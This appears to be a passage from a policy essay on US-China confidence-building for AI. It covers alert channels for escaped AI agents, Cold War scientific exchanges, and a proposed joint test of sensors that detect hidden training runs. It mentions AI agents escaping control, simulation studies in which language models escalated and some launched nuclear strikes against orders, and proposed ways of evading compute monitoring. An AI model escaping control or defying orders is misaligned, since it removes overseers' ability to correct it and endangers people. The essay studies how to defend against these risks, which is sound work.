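Kydd's theory of trust shows when an alert would still be useful. Suppose Chinese officials find an intrusion and think there is a 40 per cent chance that it is an accident. They expect Washington to send an alert after 80 per cent of accidents, and to send a false one with 40 per cent of deliberate attacks. When an alert arrives, the probability of an accident rises to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.24), or 57 per cent, which helps somewhat but would reassure few officials.

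The alert would be more credible if it came with a working method for shutting the agent down. An attacker would rarely provide one, because it would end the attack. If Washington would supply a method in 70 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks, the probability of an accident rises to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.06), or 82 per cent. An apology alone is much weaker evidence, because an attacker could apologise and still continue the attack.

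The problem is worse when Washington does not know about accidents. If companies reported only half of their accidents to the government in time, the share of accidents followed by an alert would fall from 80 to 40 per cent. This equals the share of attacks accompanied by a false alert, so an alert would leave the estimate unchanged at 40 per cent. Requiring companies to report quickly would therefore make American warnings more believable as well as more frequent.

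Once the channel exists, an intrusion without an alert also looks more deliberate. With the original figures, it would have only an 18 per cent chance of being an accident. A government that had promised to send warnings, but whose companies did not tell it about an accident, could therefore look guiltier than if it had never made the promise.

### An alert can expose a weakness

Any warning a government sends also gives its rival information. An American alert about an escaped agent would reveal that a company's security had failed, and perhaps that the company had an unusually capable model. A Chinese report of an intrusion would show which attacks China's engineers could detect and, by omission, which they could not. If the agent had used a flaw in common software, the other side might learn from the alert how to use it too. Each government could also worry that the other would leak the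 message to embarrass it.

The nuclear centres' standard forms offer a partial answer. A first alert could give the time, the network concerned, the addresses involved and a contact, most of which the receiving country will usually learn anyway by studying its own computers. It could leave out the model's name, its test scores and the method of escape. A software flaw is harder to handle, because the receiver may need to know about it to stop the agent. Sending the details to the software's maker at the same time would let it start on a repair before either intelligence service had much chance to exploit the flaw.

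Some incidents would still be too sensitive to report. If a company lost control of a model inside a secret government project and no foreign network was affected, officials would have strong reasons to keep quiet. The channel would not reduce that risk, just as the naval agreement did not reduce the risk from submarines.

Harjani considers the notification system a readily achievable confidence-building measure, but doubts that the two governments would use it effectively. The record with China supports his doubt. Daily test messages and regular exercises would give each side some evidence, before a crisis, of whether the other would respond. If Beijing's duty officers answered routine tests within half an hour for a year, Washington would have better grounds to expect an answer in a crisis, although China's leadership could still order the officers not to respond. The two governments could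 start the tests now, before they agree on a threshold.

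## Exchanges between scientists

A duty officer can pass on a warning about an escaped AI agent, but it may take a specialist to judge whether the explanation that comes with it makes sense. Scientists from rival countries can get to know each other's work before an emergency. They can also talk when their governments will not, because nothing they say is binding.

Experts can agree on what terms mean, so that negotiators don't discover too late that the two sides define "serious incident" differently. They can also discuss ideas that a diplomat could not mention without seeming to offer them. A specialist who questions a foreign colleague about an experiment learns how competent the colleague is, and sometimes whether the answers are honest. These exchanges help a government only if someone reports the findings to it and officials listen.

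### Kurchatov at Harwell

In the early 1950s the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States kept their research on controlled nuclear fusion secret. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and supplies much of the energy of a hydrogen bomb, but physicists hoped to use it in power stations. Secrecy allowed false alarms. In 1951 President Juan Perón of Argentina announced that a physicist working for him had achieved controlled fusion. The claim was untrue, but it spurred on the Soviet and American programmes, according to a history of the field by the IAEA (2008), the United Nations' nuclear agency.

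Igor Kurchatov, who had run the Soviet bomb project since the war, asked his government in early 1956 to declassify fusion research. He argued that it had a peaceful purpose and needed international cooperation. That April he travelled to Britain with Khrushchev and lectured to about 300 physicists at Harwell, the centre of British atomic research. He described Soviet experiments with pinches, in which a strong electric current squeezes hot gas into a thin column, and showed equations and high-speed photographs. According to *60 years ago*, an account by the international fusion project ITER, the audience found that Soviet scientists had followed much the same path as the British and Americans.

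This audience was hard to mislead because it had seen similar results in its own secret experiments. Kurchatov also warned that neutrons from a pinch could look like a sign of fusion but have another cause. Nevertheless, in January 1958 Harwell's director, Sir John Cockcroft, told the press he was "90 per cent certain" that a British machine called Zeta had produced fusion, which it had not. The lecture had shown British physicists how good their Soviet colleagues were, but it did not prevent the mistake Kurchatov had warned about.

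Western governments responded slowly. Some officials, especially in Washington, suspected a trick to make naive physicists give away secrets. When a member of Parliament asked whether Britain would now release more of its own work, the minister R. A. Butler replied that the lecture required no "special acceleration" of declassification (Hansard (1956)). Britain and the United States released a large part of their research in January 1958 and the rest on 30 August, two days before a United Nations conference in Geneva. About 5,000 scientists attended, and some saw working fusion machines.

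Kurchatov's lecture probably made secrecy harder to defend, but it was not the only reason secrecy eased. Butler said that Britain was already reducing its restrictions, and by 1958 all three countries knew that fusion power was far off, so they had less to lose by sharing research and more need of help. The lecture was also weak evidence of Soviet intentions in Kydd's sense, since a state seeking dominance could have disclosed the same research at little loss to itself.

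### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Thirty years later, American and Soviet scientists took on the monitoring of underground nuclear tests, a subject with direct military importance. The Reagan administration doubted that instruments could detect small tests, and it accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which neither country had ratified.

On 28 May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed to set up monitoring stations near both countries' test sites. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, signed for the Academy. Three participants recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) that he obtained government approval over a weekend. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their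 equipment on 9 July.

The scientists placed three stations in a triangle, each 200 to 300 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site. In 1987 they installed better instruments in boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there was less noise. They also set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes at known times and places, to compare the recorded waves with the known size of each explosion. A matching triangle of stations around the Nevada test site began operating in early 1988.

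*Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Амрамина and Пилипенко, 2018), a Russian-language history of the project, gives the main results. Three stations could detect explosions as small as about 0.01 kilotons and locate them to within 3 to 5 kilometres. Kazakh rock absorbed less seismic energy, so an explosion at Semipalatinsk produced waves more than twice as large as those from an equal explosion in Nevada. An analyst who judged Soviet tests by Nevada data, and assumed that wave size rose in proportion to explosive power, would mistake a lawful 100-kiloton Soviet test for one of more than 200 kilotons. After further measurements in 1988, specialists from both countries concluded that Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk had never exceeded the limit.

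Амрамина and Пилипенко learned from interviews with participants that most of this did not surprise seismologists. The project was valuable because it showed it to politicians and the public. Soviet censors had made that harder by cutting articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals, including articles that cleared the Soviet Union.

Soviet scientists had less access than Americans at first. In November 1986 the State Department refused to let Soviet seismologists enter Nevada, although Americans were already working in Kazakhstan, so the visitors had to choose their station sites from maps and data. But that August the House of Representatives had voted to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues credit the vote to Soviet openness. That is plausible, but winning over the Senate took six more years.

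The two governments then ran their own experiment, in which each measured the other's nuclear explosion on site, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The US government wanted to promote CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable buried close to the bomb, and after the second explosion the White House declared that CORRTEX had been shown to be effective (Reagan Library (1988)). Many seismologists still preferred seismic measurements, because CORRTEX worked poorly below about 75 kilotons. A protocol signed in June 1990 allowed both on-site measurements and seismic stations, and the two countries ratified the 1974 treaty that year.

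Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The protocol is stronger evidence that the experiment succeeded than memories of friendship are, but these acquaintances led to the next programme.

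### The weapons laboratories after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, American officials worried that Russia could lose control of its weapons, nuclear materials and unpaid experts. In February 1992 the directors of the two countries' weapons-design laboratories visited each other. Siegfried Hecker, then head of Los Alamos, went to the formerly secret cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk, as he recalls in *Nuclear cooperation essential*.

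The laboratories started with basic physics. In late 1993 Sarov sent Los Alamos, by FedEx, an explosive device that generates intense magnetic fields, according to CISAC's *When science brought Americans and Russians together*. A joint paper by Chernyshev, Mokhov and Pavlovskii of the Russian laboratory and American colleagues reports more than thirty joint experiments. Work on guarding nuclear material followed. The Soviet Union had produced about 1,200 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, some of it protected by outdated security systems. GAO, which audits for Congress, found in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996) that American help had started slowly but was gaining momentum.

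An unofficial workshop in Washington in October 1991 had an even larger result. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to Mikhailov, by then a deputy minister, that Moscow could dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The two governments adopted the idea, and between 1993 and 2013 they turned 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, from roughly 20,000 warheads, into about half the fuel that American nuclear power stations used. This is unusually clear evidence that an exchange between experts affected policy, because the proposal can be traced to a named person at a known meeting.

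Hecker's claims for the laboratory programme are broader. In his *Epilogue* (2023) to a two-volume history of it, he writes that none of the West's fears came true and that the Russian complex had no serious nuclear accident, lost very little material and leaked little expertise. The history relies on the testimony of more than 100 participants, as Arms Control Today's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* notes, and these participants had reason to value their own work. Hecker also credits American government money and the dedication of Russian staff, and nobody can tell how many thefts would have occurred without the laboratories' help.

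The scientists' trust in one another did not protect the programme from politics. After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, both governments stopped their weapons scientists from meeting, even at conferences. Russia ended most cooperation on guarding nuclear materials that December. In the autumn of 2016, it suspended or terminated three more nuclear agreements, including one on scientific research (Hecker 2016).

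### How much Pugwash changed

The Pugwash conferences are the best-known meetings of this kind. They began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel writes that such discussions sometimes served as an informal "backchannel" between governments.

Pugwash had a documented influence on the test-ban talks. At an unofficial Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground tests without foreign staff. That December, the Soviet government offered to accept three of them on its territory, and Khrushchev mentioned the stations in a letter to Kennedy. The proposal did not produce an agreement, because the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

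The evidence that these exchanges influenced policy on missile defence is weaker. In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that such defences would not stop a determined attacker, and in 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting them. But in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still defended the systems in talks with President Johnson. The scientists may have prepared Soviet experts to change their minds later, but the systems' cost and technical failures were also reasons to limit them. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, but the award does not establish which decisions it altered.

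### The AI dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble Pugwash most closely. They bring together senior Chinese and Western computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and some governance specialists. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers.

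No government appears to have adopted the list. Two months later, companies in Seoul promised to define intolerable risks, and in 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory used the term "red lines" in its safety framework. The list may have influenced both, but the ideas were already circulating, and neither can be traced to the list in the way that Khrushchev's letter can be traced to London.

A second series focuses on international security. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of Track II talks since October 2019. Scholars, former officials and retired officers have taken part. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the two institutions have produced three reports on AI terms. Xiao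 Qian of CISS says Track II meetings between China and the United States have covered loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and confidence-building measures.

The terminology reports are modest but useful, as the dispute over "super intelligence" incidents shows. The talks' effect on policy is harder to show. The participants had discussed military AI for five years before Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear launches in 2024. The United States had already adopted that policy in 2022, so if the talks influenced either government, it was more likely China's, but no public document establishes that they did.

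The mix of participants may have limited what the talks could achieve. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, want the talks to include more scientists and to give a role to American national laboratories, including their employer, Sandia. The official meeting in Geneva in 2024 had a related problem. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards trade.

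Government safety institutes have the technical staff that many dialogues lack. An international network of them began work in November 2024, with members including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a Meta model together to try out joint methods. China set up its own association of safety research bodies in February 2025, but it has no comparable programme with the American institute. When the American institute tested DeepSeek's models, it worked alone and published an unflattering comparison. Chinese scientists might have found the same result easier to accept if they had helped design the test.

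### What rivals can safely share

MacCarthy and Schonander want official experts to exchange methods without bargaining over them. Each side would explain how it tests for dangers and reduces them, and neither would make its precautions depend on the other's. This suits safety research because a better test is useful to a country even if its rival never adopts it, though some topics are much safer to share than others.

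| Topic | What the two sides could exchange | What could help a competitor or attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | How to run, score and repeat a test | Exact questions, which a developer could train its model to pass, and techniques that bring out a model's hidden abilities |
| Incident analysis | The order of events and which safeguard failed | Software flaws that nobody has repaired |
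| Verification tools | Sensor designs and error rates | Ways to deceive the sensors |
| Methods for controlling models | General findings about what fails | Training recipes that also make a model more useful |

Exchanges between scientists could usefully begin with tests of how AI behaves in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which five language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five escalated, and most chose violent or nuclear action in rare cases. A later study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against orders, and that better reasoning did not remove the problem. Chinese and American researchers could run the same scenarios on their own countries' models and compare how often the models escalated, without either side having to explain how it trained them.

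Verification tools matter more in the long run. Fujimoto and Benz note that experts do not yet agree on what they can learn by examining the inside of an AI model, but both countries' scientists can measure the power used and the data exchanged by the computers that train it.

### A joint test

The Kazakhstan project suggests an experiment. American and Chinese researchers could find out whether sensors outside a computer cluster can measure a training run of known size and detect one that the host has not declared. A university in each country would provide about 100 AI chips of a kind it already owned, so nobody would have to export any. The work would have five steps:

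1. Both teams build identical sensors for electrical power and for the timing and volume of traffic between chips. They take some of the sensors apart at random to look for hidden equipment.
2. Each host trains a small, harmless model on public data and declares the number of operations. The visitors use these runs to calibrate the sensors, as the seismologists used their chemical explosions.
3. The host then runs 40 sessions of ordinary computing and adds a secret training run to 20 of them, chosen at random. It seals a record of which ones.
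4. The visitors say which sessions contained a secret run and estimate its size. Both teams open the record and publish the rates of missed runs and false alarms.
5. The host repeats the trial while trying to disguise the training as work for customers.

Training on 100 chips for a day, at the speed and utilisation used earlier, would take about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 3,000 times less than the European Union's threshold. The chemical explosions were likewise about a thousand times weaker than a typical nuclear test. The models would have no military value, but the teams would learn how reliable their instruments were.

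Calibration could also prevent a false accusation. American chips are a poor guide to the power use of Chinese chips, just as Nevada's rock was a poor guide to Kazakhstan's for estimating the size of Soviet nuclear tests. The teams could test both kinds of chip and publish a correction for the difference that experts in each country had checked.

The disguise round also has a nuclear precedent. American opponents of a test ban warned that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In theory, this would weaken the signal by a factor of about 200, but in a 1966 experiment in a Mississippi salt mine, the factor was only about 60. AI researchers have likewise proposed many ways to evade monitoring, and a trial would show which work.

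Twenty secret runs would be too few to prove much, because even if the visitors found all of them, the true detection rate could be as low as 86 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If they found all of 60 runs, that lower limit would rise to 95 per cent. The experiment would not help anyone find a hidden data centre. Sensors that work on 100 chips might fail on 100,000, so the teams would have to repeat the experiment on larger clusters before a government relied on it.

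### Spies, permission and influence

Scientific exchanges can serve espionage. In July 1989 American and Soviet physicists tested radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. A Soviet neutron detector on a helicopter picked up the ship's nuclear warheads from up to 70 metres away. Soviet physicists later told their American colleagues that the system had also flown over American ships carrying nuclear weapons. A sensor that measures a rival's AI training run could be just as useful for spying.

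If the proposed test used public data, small models and existing chips, there would be little to steal. The greater risk is that researchers would disclose what they know. An engineer from a leading laboratory might reveal a training method over dinner, or a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit a participant. The organisers could reduce this risk by choosing specialists in hardware and measurement who do not work on the newest models, but they would then miss some of the best experts.

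Critics also object that Beijing decides which Chinese scientists may attend and what they can say. Soviet delegates needed permission too. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, Velikhov said he had discussed the seismic stations with Gorbachev and Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, and had permission to proceed. His access to Soviet leaders let him open the area around a test site to foreigners. A delegate under state control may therefore be a good messenger even if they are a poor source of candid opinion. Sealed records and shared instruments help because their results do not depend on anyone's candour.

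Americans face pressure too. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) warns that researchers on both sides may avoid honest discussions if they fear trouble with future travel or damage to their employers. She suggests meeting online or in third countries. Singapore could host the planning sessions, although the measurements would still have to take place where the chips are.

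The hardest problem may be getting officials to use the results. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities understand the newest AI but governments make the decisions. Officials can also choose whichever expert agrees with them, as the Reagan administration did in the argument over Soviet tests. The organisers of a joint test should therefore ask both governments beforehand to name an office that will receive the findings and reply in writing. They should also invite legislators to watch. In 1987 three members of the House of Representatives travelled to Kazakhstan to see a seismic station. Von Hippel and colleagues concluded from such visits that demonstrations attract far more attention from governments than papers do.
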